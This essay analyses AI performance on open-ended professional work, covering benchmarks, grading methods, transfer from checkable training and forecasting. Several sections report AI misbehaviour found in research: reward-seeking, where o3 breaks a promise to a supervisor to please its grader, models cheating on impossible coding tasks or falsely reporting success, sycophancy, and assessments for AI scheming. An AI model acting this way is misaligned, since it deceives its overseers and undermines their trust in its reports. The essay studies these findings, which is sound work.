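Six models answered every question, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. The experts marked each checklist item as met, partly met or missed. They also scored each answer from 1 to 5 on a rubric of five qualities, such as reasoning and communication, and ranked the answers by preference. Grading all six answers to one question took about five hours. Arnal and colleagues counted a question as solved if the answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the rubric.

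| | Questions solved | Checklist met | Average rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% | 3.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 51.5% | 3.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 47.5% | 3.64 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 42.9% | 3.41 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 37.8% | 3.04 |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that even the best models fall well short of professional standards. The checklist results strongly support this, since human experts scored 33 points higher than Fable 5. On the rubric, however, the experts led by only 0.19 points, much less than the 1.1-point gap between the best and worst models.

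The checklist probably exaggerates the human advantage, because the same people wrote the questions, the checklists and the human answers. Suppose a litigator writes a question about an $80,000 settlement offer and puts "explain how the settlement will be taxed" on the checklist. She is unlikely to forget tax in her own answer, but another good litigator might, and would lose credit just as a model would. The researchers would need answers from experts who hadn't seen the checklists to find out how much of the 33-point gap this explains.

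The preference rankings are less affected by this problem. The graders put the expert's answer first 74% of the time, without knowing that a person had written one of the answers. They had also marked the checklists, which may have influenced their preferences, but the rankings are still decent evidence that the experts' answers were better.

The selection process also favored questions that are hard for models. Question writers had to revise each question or its checklist until an automatic grader scored a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at no more than 60% of the checklist. This took about 30 attempts on average. Models would therefore probably do better on the questions managers ordinarily ask, just as they would on factual questions easier than those in AA-Omniscience.

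The two experts who graded the same answer often disagreed. Their scores correlated at 0.52 on the checklist, which asks narrower questions, and at only 0.29 on the rubric.

Averaging over many questions still gave a stable ranking. Arnal and colleagues calculated that about 150 questions would have been enough to establish it. The ten harshest graders and the ten most lenient produced nearly the same order, though the harshest didn't clearly separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.5. A company choosing a model for this kind of question can therefore put some trust in the ranking. But a manager judging a single plan can rely much less on its score, since a second expert could easily give it a very different one.

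A model judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, reproduced the order of the experts' rubric scores but exaggerated the differences between them. It gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54, where the experts gave 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72, where the experts gave 3.04. The judge's 4.54 is not comparable with the 4.33 that the experts gave human answers, because the graders were different.

EuroExec measures the quality of the advice, but Arnal and colleagues didn't compare these results with the same models' scores on checkable questions, so it can't show whether a factual benchmark would have predicted them.

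### Context, tools, house standards or judgment

A newly hired lawyer may write a poor first memo for reasons unrelated to legal judgment. She may not have seen the client's medical records, know how to search the firm's files, or know that the partners want the recommendation in the first paragraph. Models can fail for the same reasons. A firm can fix these problems by supplying documents, better software or a style guide, but poor judgment is harder to fix.

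EuroExec rules out weak tool use as an explanation for its results, because the models had no tools. Missing documents can't explain the gap either, because the questions contained the information their authors thought necessary. But those authors had lived through the cases and may have considered a point essential because of how events turned out, so a model could give reasonable advice and still miss it.

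In EuroExec, the models did relatively well on following local rules and customs, and worst on reasoning. This is weak evidence that they struggle more with judgment than with unfamiliar local practice. It is weak because answers that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the others. The graders may have let an overall impression influence every score.

Any of the four explanations could account for part of the gap at Epoch, since the models had to find context, use tools and satisfy Epoch's editors. When analyzing a data center, two Claude models met the standard for a contractor but not the one for an employee. Some of what they lacked on that task may have been knowledge of how Epoch works. Contractors lack that knowledge too, which makes their standard a useful comparison.

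Missing context and unfamiliarity with house style don't explain all of the failures. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's charts. GPT-6 Astra didn't see why 22% of the runs had failed, even though it had set the output limit itself and so had the information it needed. A careful outsider with no knowledge of Epoch could have caught that mistake. One experiment can't show how often models make such mistakes.

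In one of METR's two judgment tasks, its staff decided whether an evaluation design was good, so a model might have lost credit for proposing something that another organization would have valued. The other task, scoring philosophical arguments, probably depends much less on knowing METR's preferences or using software. The models' poorer results on that task are therefore better evidence of weak judgment, provided the correct scores didn't simply reflect a few people's tastes.

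Together, the studies suggest that poor judgment is part of the problem, but none measures how large a part. Epoch could learn more by repeating the tasks after giving a model extensive files on past projects, including comments from Epoch's editors. If the scores hardly changed, missing context and unfamiliar standards would be much less plausible explanations.

### A delay or a barrier

Each of these results measures a model at one point in time, and models are improving quickly. The gap may be a delay, in which case models will reach professional standards later on open-ended work than on checkable tasks, or a barrier, in which case their progress on open-ended work will level off below those standards, at least with current methods.

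Some evidence suggests that results carry over after a delay. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and METR's ratings of evaluation designs rose within a year. At Epoch, the score of Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, if the two rounds are comparable. Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, had earlier tried to automate his own tasks, and the models failed them all. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade, and Epoch has since begun to automate one of its tasks.

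Pass marks can hide this kind of progress. A model that goes from meeting 40% of Epoch's criteria to 65% and then 82% fails the task every time, so a manager who asks only whether the work is good enough will see no change. Near the pass mark, a small improvement can look like a sudden jump. In EuroExec, Fable 5 met 1.6 times as much of the checklist as Mistral Large but solved 3.1 times as many questions. Fable 5's average of 61.9% was just above the 60% pass mark, while Mistral Large's was far below it.

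OpenAI's models did not improve steadily on Epoch's tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, no better than GPT-6 Astra in October. The AI commentator Zvi (2026) argues in *AI #197* that the newer model is intelligent but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". Kan and colleagues' ranking conflicts with these assessments, so it is unclear whether the model stalled on open-ended work in general or only on Epoch's tasks.

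Progress may also be slower where answers are hard to check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted in training. It cautioned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger case that benchmark trends are a poor guide to real work. Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

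These ratios depend on how Naam converted benchmark scores into hours, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. But Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has also said its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original ones, so the gap isn't just a product of Naam's method.

Even if the gap between checkable and open-ended work keeps growing, models may only be delayed in reaching a given level on open-ended work. Suppose models can do checkable tasks that take a person 8 hours, but open-ended tasks that take only 15 minutes, a ratio of 32. If the first figure doubles every 4 months and the second every 8, then after 40 months models can do 8-hour open-ended tasks too, even though the ratio has grown to 1,024.

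Progress that slows as models approach the professional standard would suggest a barrier. The current results can't show whether this is happening, because they cover too few generations of models and some of the tasks have changed. To find out, testers would need to keep the same tasks for several years and have the same graders score old and new answers together, so that a change in the graders' standards isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

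Scores are rising, so a complete standstill is unlikely, but models may still not reach the standard. Hong and colleagues point out that models may have met the easier criteria first. If most of the remaining criteria require judgment, a model's average at Epoch could rise from 82% to 95%, and someone would still have to check whether the main finding resulted from a mistake in the setup.

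## How training on checkable tasks affects open-ended work

Whether models catch up on open-ended work depends partly on how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can often grade answers in mathematics and coding, but it can't grade most advice. For that, developers rely on the approval of people, or of other models that predict what people would approve. The two kinds of grading discourage different errors, so a model can improve a lot on one kind of task and much less on the other.

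### What each grader rewards

For many mathematics problems, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs a set of tests. A model can't earn these points by sounding confident. The check can still make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct solution because the answer is in an unexpected format. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the check needn't be perfect, but it must be reliable enough that pursuing a higher score improves the real work.

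A check on the final answer also can't detect bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. A proof may have no short answer to check, so the grader has to judge every step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this. Experts marked 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect in 200 solutions to recent, mostly open-ended competition problems, and 29 models tried to reproduce the marks. The weaker graders accepted nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it caught only about one wrong step in ten. GPT-5's accuracy was about 87%, with correct and incorrect steps given equal weight.

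Partial correctness can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. A step also counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. This strict marking seems fair for a proof, and for a settlement memo whose recommendation relies on a wrong damages cap.

When a task has no answer key, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a "reward model" to predict those preferences, and then train the main model to get high scores from it. This rewards whatever people like, including agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people more often preferred answers matching their own beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update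 to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

A lawyer who says she thinks her case is strong could therefore get a memo that wrongly agrees with her but gives the correct year for every court decision. Training against an answer key would have reduced errors in the years, while training on approval could have made the bad advice more likely.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks training on checkable tasks helps with other tasks too. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't."

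Amodei compared this with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of mostly literary text, and its skill didn't extend far beyond that. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had specifically taught it, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way when developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, a model trained on enough different tasks would learn general skills, so developers wouldn't need to train it on settlement advice.

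Those skills could include splitting a problem into steps, trying a second method and looking for the mistake when the results differ. A model that learns to do this in mathematics could do the same with a damages estimate. The small model that became better at judging its own trivia answers after training on mathematics is a modest example of such transfer.

Amodei still has some doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He said that if progress falls short, it will be because models master verifiable tasks but only partly generalize to the rest. A commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agrees with him about generalization but adds that models often do less well outside the tasks they were trained on. It also notes that many tasks, such as writing a settlement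 memo, have verifiable parts.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute offer another explanation for some of the apparent transfer. Good writing is hard to specify, but people can recognize it, so developers can train models on writing directly, using human feedback. If that is why models write well, their writing isn't evidence that skill at mathematics carries over to tasks that people are bad at judging.

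### Separating the questions from the grader

To find out what transfers, researchers need to train a model on checkable tasks alone and see what else improves. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet had this kind of training. They trained each copy of the model on 5,000 requests and varied only the kind of request and the grader. The table shows some of the results. The first two columns give the percentage of mathematics and programming problems solved. The last two give win rates against another model's replies to open-ended requests, as judged by a third model.

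| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
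| Conversation with reward model, then mathematics with answer check | 80.4 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Amodei is right that training on checkable tasks can improve open-ended work. Training only on mathematics problems, and checking only the answers, raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2. Practice with the conversational format probably doesn't explain the gain, because a copy trained to imitate 5,000 example conversations scored only 12.6.

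But the gains from answer checking leveled off well below those from training on conversations. General-Reasoner-4B, another model trained with answer checking, used 46 times as many questions as the copies trained on 5,000, yet scored about the same on open-ended requests. Transfer in the other direction was stronger. Training on conversations with a reward model that had no access to correct answers improved performance in mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did.

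The last row of the table shows that a model can improve on checkable questions while getting worse at open-ended ones, on at least one measure. After the copy trained on conversations was trained further on mathematics, its mathematics score rose by 1.2 points and its AlpacaEval score fell by 9. Its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, so the evidence of harm is mixed.

All the open-ended scores measure what a judge model prefers, not whether the advice is right. The reward model had learned from human preferences, so training with it targeted something close to what the tests measure. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the main training methods in the same order but found a much smaller advantage on AlpacaEval, where the conversation-trained copy scored 21.9 and the mathematics-trained copy scored 8.9. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence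 that some benefit carries over, but it can't show whether the training would reduce errors in settlement advice.

There is also some evidence that caution transfers less easily than skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained systems to imitate either a teacher that only did the task or one that also avoided and handled risks. The tasks included flying a simulated drone and managing customer records. The systems imitated both teachers about equally well on the tasks they trained on, but on new tasks they were considerably worse at imitating the safe teacher than the other one.

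Slutzky and colleagues suggest that this is partly because safe behavior depends on the task in a more complicated way. They proved that, for a simple kind of control problem, a small change in the task can require a much larger change in the best safe behavior than in the best behavior that ignores safety. The same could be true in law, where one missing document may hardly change how a lawyer writes a memo but change whether she should recommend a settlement. But the systems learned by imitation, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

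### AI-written safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues apply these concerns to a task with much higher stakes than a lawsuit. Some researchers hope to use AI agents to study whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. The agents would run experiments and write papers, and people and agents would combine the findings into a safety assessment. In it, they would estimate the probability that the next system is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the probability looks low enough, the developer would deploy the system, which would then help assess its successor.

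Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Some of the necessary tasks are hard to supervise, meaning that they have no clear criteria and human judgment of them is systematically flawed.
2. On those tasks, human approval is an unreliable training signal.
3. Training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.
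4. The errors in different pieces of research are correlated, so a large body of evidence can be much weaker than it looks.
5. Developers could train agents on easier tasks instead, but they can't confirm that the skill carries over without judging performance on the hard ones.

The first premise is plausible. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so researchers must judge what experiments on weaker systems or in artificial settings imply about it. Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that experts can be collectively wrong in such judgments. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, which doesn't exist.

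Joe Carlsmith gives a reason for more optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025): much AI safety research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. A reader of Bowkis and colleagues' forum post also objected that their model of research is too simple, and asked how it accounts for serendipity and adapting to new problems. Both objections have some force, since physicists did eventually abandon the aether.

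But they did so after decades of further experiments. If a developer deploys a dangerous system because of a mistaken assessment, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. The first premise therefore requires only that people sometimes misjudge an important question without having time to discover their error, not that they judge research badly in general.

### When approval and correctness separate

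An experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, seemed to support the second premise. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

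Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness barely changed. When the reward model was based on general human preferences, people accepted 46.7% of wrong answers about the stories before training and 70.2% afterward. The trained model sometimes invented supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tended to try, even when the code was wrong.

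*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats this as a powerful real-world demonstration of what happens when training rewards the wrong thing. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported that they had examined the code and found serious problems. The software had cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't receive the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

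A follow-up experiment gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When the newer model was used with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three original set-ups and didn't rerun the part with human judges. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. Many real reviewers do work with limited information, but the original paper didn't mention the missing text. The missing text makes the result much less surprising, because a model that can't find the right answer, graded by someone who can't recognize it, can only learn to be persuasive.

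The corrected experiment is encouraging for tasks where the grader can check the answer against a source, even if the grader learned from general human preferences. Settlement advice can't be checked this way, because a reviewer can read the whole file and still not know what a jury would do. Neither version of the experiment pairs a model that could find the right answer with a grader that couldn't recognize it, the case that matters most for Bowkis and colleagues' argument.

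### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to aim for the grader's approval itself, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do the task properly behave identically whenever the grader rewards proper work. In one example selected for the paper, the user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

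Højmark and colleagues couldn't simply tell a model what its grader preferred and watch what it did, because the model might recognize this as a test. They instead changed its beliefs through training:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
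2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. They compared how often each copy used each style. If both copies tended to follow the grader, the model was reward-seeking.

They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified which one each model had been trained to please.

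In one task, versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more as training continued, while how it chose between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

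In another experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased how much the grader's supposed preferences affected the model's behavior, from an average of 33 percentage points to 86.

This suggests how errors could fall on checkable questions but not elsewhere. If the answer key is right, a model that tries to please the grader will try to give correct answers, and its error rate will fall as it gets better at the task. When it writes settlement advice, the same model could write whatever it expects a reviewer to like. Its score on checkable questions would be the same whether it had learned to please the grader or to be correct.

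Højmark and colleagues didn't test legal advice, and they warn that their results apply only to the kinds of tasks they tested. A model might pay attention to graders when coding, where it has had a lot of practice with them, but not in conversation. The versions of o3 also came from a training run without safety training, so the results don't show how often a released model behaves this way. But they make it harder to assume that more training on checkable tasks will automatically make a model more honest on other tasks.

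### The errors that reviewers miss

The third premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose a model writes 100 settlement memos, of which 20 contain errors that reviewers notice and another 10 contain errors that they miss. Training on the reviewers' approval fixes 18 of the 20 memos with noticeable errors and none of the other 10. The share of memos with errors falls from 30% to 12%, but reviewers now catch only 2 of the 12 bad memos. If the firm cuts review time because reviewers reject so few memos, more bad memos could reach clients than before.

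With the same amount of review, however, clients still receive 10 bad memos, so they are no worse off. Training increases the harm only if it adds hidden errors, perhaps by teaching the model to defend weak advice more persuasively. If hidden errors rise from 10 to 15, the error rate still falls, to 17%, but clients receive 15 bad memos instead of 10. Wen and colleagues' experiment seemed to show something like this, so its problems weaken the more alarming form of the premise, that training adds hidden errors. The milder form, that the remaining errors are harder to catch, doesn't depend on the experiment.

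Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect reviewers to miss errors. Agents might make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent building a test for scheming could name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the system being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read, and future research could depend on ideas that people can't follow.

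Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Testers could recognize these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. Reviewers can also improve, for example by using a strong model to look for mistakes, and GPT-5's marks on the competition proofs suggest that this can help. A reviewer with more time or better tools than the graders used in training would catch some errors that training left behind.

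### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if each paper is sound, people can misjudge what the papers show together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next system isn't scheming. The risk looks very low if the papers are independent, but they might all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

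Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that before reading the papers, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance the system is scheming. In each study, a safe system always gets a reassuring result, while a scheming one gets one 25% of the time. If the ten studies are independent, a scheming system has a 0.25<sup>10</sup> chance, or about one in a million, of passing all of them. Ten reassuring results would therefore lower the developer's estimate that the system is scheming to about one in a million.

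Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case every study is reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. A scheming system then has just over a 10% chance of passing all ten. If it passes them all, the chance that it is scheming is 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 9%, nearly 100,000 times the earlier figure. Another 90 papers that relied on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

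A settlement memo can have the same weakness. It might cite ten similar verdicts to show that the client should refuse $80,000, but if they all come from a database that leaves out cases plaintiffs lost, they are hardly better evidence than one verdict.

Human researchers share assumptions too, so the fourth premise needs a reason why AI would make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues point out that copies of an agent share training data and parameters, and that agents trained with the same reward model inherit its biases. Using models from several companies would help, but less than one might expect if those models were trained on much of the same text.

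One advantage of correlated errors is that finding one can expose the rest. A lawyer who discovers that the database is incomplete knows to distrust all ten verdicts, whereas ten unrelated mistakes would each need a separate search. This helps only if someone thinks to check the database, so asking which assumptions the papers share is probably more useful than commissioning another paper of the same kind.

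### From easy tasks to hard ones

If approval is unreliable on hard tasks, developers can train on easier ones and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it might learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a system is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only to predict the results of bad tests, and a developer who can't tell a good new experiment from a bad one won't notice.

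The fifth premise is correct that developers can't measure transfer directly in this situation. They can still get indirect evidence, for example by using tasks that specialists can judge but the people supervising the training can't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this, and they also hope for a theory that predicts when skills transfer. Either approach leaves some doubt about whether the hardest tasks resemble the ones researchers studied, though the amount of doubt can vary.

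In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this indirect kind. They tested ways of getting a model to label statements as true or false without giving it correct labels for that task. One method trained a simple detector on the model's internal activity while it judged easy statements about which of two numbers was larger, then applied the detector to harder tasks. Other methods used no correct labels at all, such as looking for a pattern of internal activity that gave opposite labels to contradictory statements.

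Such methods had done well on standard datasets, so Canavan and colleagues added complications common in real tasks. When a prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them more by whether they were liberal or conservative than by whether they were correct.

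Training on easy statements did have an advantage in one test: telling malicious computer commands from safe ones when nearly all the available examples were safe. The detector trained on number comparisons ranked a safe example above a malicious one 87% of the time with the larger of two models, while no method without labels exceeded 75%. With the smaller model, the detector's figure was only 67%.

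In the test most relevant to advice, solutions to mathematics problems were mixed with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but none of the methods were, and their confidence was about as high on the political claims as on the mathematics. Combining several methods helped with some complications, but not reliably.

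The models were older versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and they judged each statement without reasoning first. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of mathematics and politics was artificial. Stronger models that reason at length might do better. But the researchers could see these failures only because they had the correct labels and knew which claims were political. A law firm that trained a detector on filing deadlines and then applied it to settlement advice would get a confident score for every memo, but it could not tell from the scores that the detector was responding to how favorable the advice was to the client.

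## Building a better test and deciding how far to rely on the model

A law firm could avoid being misled in this way by testing the detector, or the model itself, on cases whose right answers it knows. A bridging test uses open-ended work whose correct result the tester knows, or will know later, but the model and its judges don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds: problems that researchers solved after the model's training data ends, and tasks that an expert can mark but a non-expert can't. A third kind puts checkable claims inside open-ended answers. None of these tests fully measures the quality of settlement advice, but they can reduce how much a lawyer has to guess.

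### Questions that time will settle

Before an appeal court rules on a disputed point of law, nobody can look up the result. Afterward, anyone can. A tester can use the delay as follows:

1. Collect questions that are still open, and write down what will count as the answer to each.
2. Have the model give a probability for each one, and save the documents it read.
3. Get forecasts on the same questions from experts or from a prediction market, where traders bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's forecast.
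4. Wait for the outcomes and score everyone.

Testers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a client a 90% chance of winning scores 0.01 if she wins and 0.81 if she loses, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

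In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) began such a test in September 2026 with 150 prediction-market questions. Every two days they saved what four search services returned for each question. Once they knew the outcomes, they had four models forecast from the saved results without seeing the market price. All four models had come out before the questions opened, so they couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. On the last forecast before each event, the models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, and the market scored 0.176.

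The main danger is that search results reveal the answer. Waiting for events is slow, so a tester may prefer to use old questions and set the search tool to ignore pages published after a cutoff date. Tao and colleagues tried this on 60 of their questions after the events. With one search service, Exa, the filtered results practically revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with these results, compared with 0.224 with results saved before the events. Date filters miss such leaks because many web pages have no date, and a website may replace its preview of a match with a report of the result without changing the date.

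Testers can avoid the wait by using research finished after the model's training data ends, as long as the model can't search for it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions that experts wrote from physics, chemistry and biology studies published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment, and the answerer has to predict the result. Fifteen models got 14% to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%.

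The experts were much better than the models at knowing when to trust their own predictions. They got about 5% right on the experiments they considered least predictable and about 80% right on those they considered most predictable. The models got about 20% right however predictable they rated the experiment. A laboratory could therefore have relied on an expert's confident predictions but not on a model's. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now old. Testing newer models would require new questions, because those models may have been trained on the papers. The original questions cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of experts' time, or about $830 and 18 hours each.

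### How well models forecast

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and similar platforms. But in spring 2026, superforecasters still had a clear lead on the market questions, with a Brier score (where lower is better) of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

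The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where access to data may matter more than judgment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable.

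A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus provides a more direct comparison, because people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead had been 20 points. In the spring 2026 tournament, they led by 1.25 points across 99 shared questions. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for that result ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The two teams were close, but the results don't establish that they were equal.

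The winning systems often combine several models with extensive searches, so a lawyer who types a question into a chatbot may get a worse forecast. She also won't have a market price to consult. *The copier line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had seen and none demonstrably beat it, so a forecaster could get a good score by copying the price.

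In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models 265 questions whose outcomes the market didn't already treat as nearly certain, and hid the market price. The models scored between 0.256 and 0.286, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. When they could see the price, they came close to the crowd's score of 0.189. The newer models in ForecastGym beat 0.25 without the price. Settlement offers have no market price, so results obtained without one are a better guide for a lawyer than ForecastBench's rankings.

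Tao and colleagues found that the average forecast of their four models was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. If half of a firm's clients win at trial, a model with low resolution might give all of them about a 50% chance. A model with high resolution might give some clients 80% and others 20%, and the clients given 80% would win more often.

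Tao and colleagues also looked at why the models sometimes did much worse than the market. Missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading, but some of the misreadings were plain. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models had read that the limits allowed at most 226, but three still put the chance between 43% and 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

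A model that is well calibrated when forecasting events may still be badly overconfident about its own work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and solved 9, or 10.3%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems where it put its chances at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Its confidence helped rank the problems, but its probabilities were far too high. If the same is true of legal work, a lawyer could use a model's stated confidence to decide which memos to check first, but not as a reason to leave any unchecked.

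### Advice as a conditional forecast

Many legal judgments resemble ordinary forecasting questions. A lawyer may need to predict whether a court will grant a motion by June, or whether the other side will raise its offer. These are one-off events, and the evidence is incomplete, but the lawyer will eventually learn what happened. Whether a client should refuse an $80,000 offer is harder to test, because the answer depends on both what would happen if she refused and what would happen if she accepted, and she can do only one.

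In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) uses the term "conditional forecasts" for questions that begin with an "if." About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still worse at them than top superforecasters.

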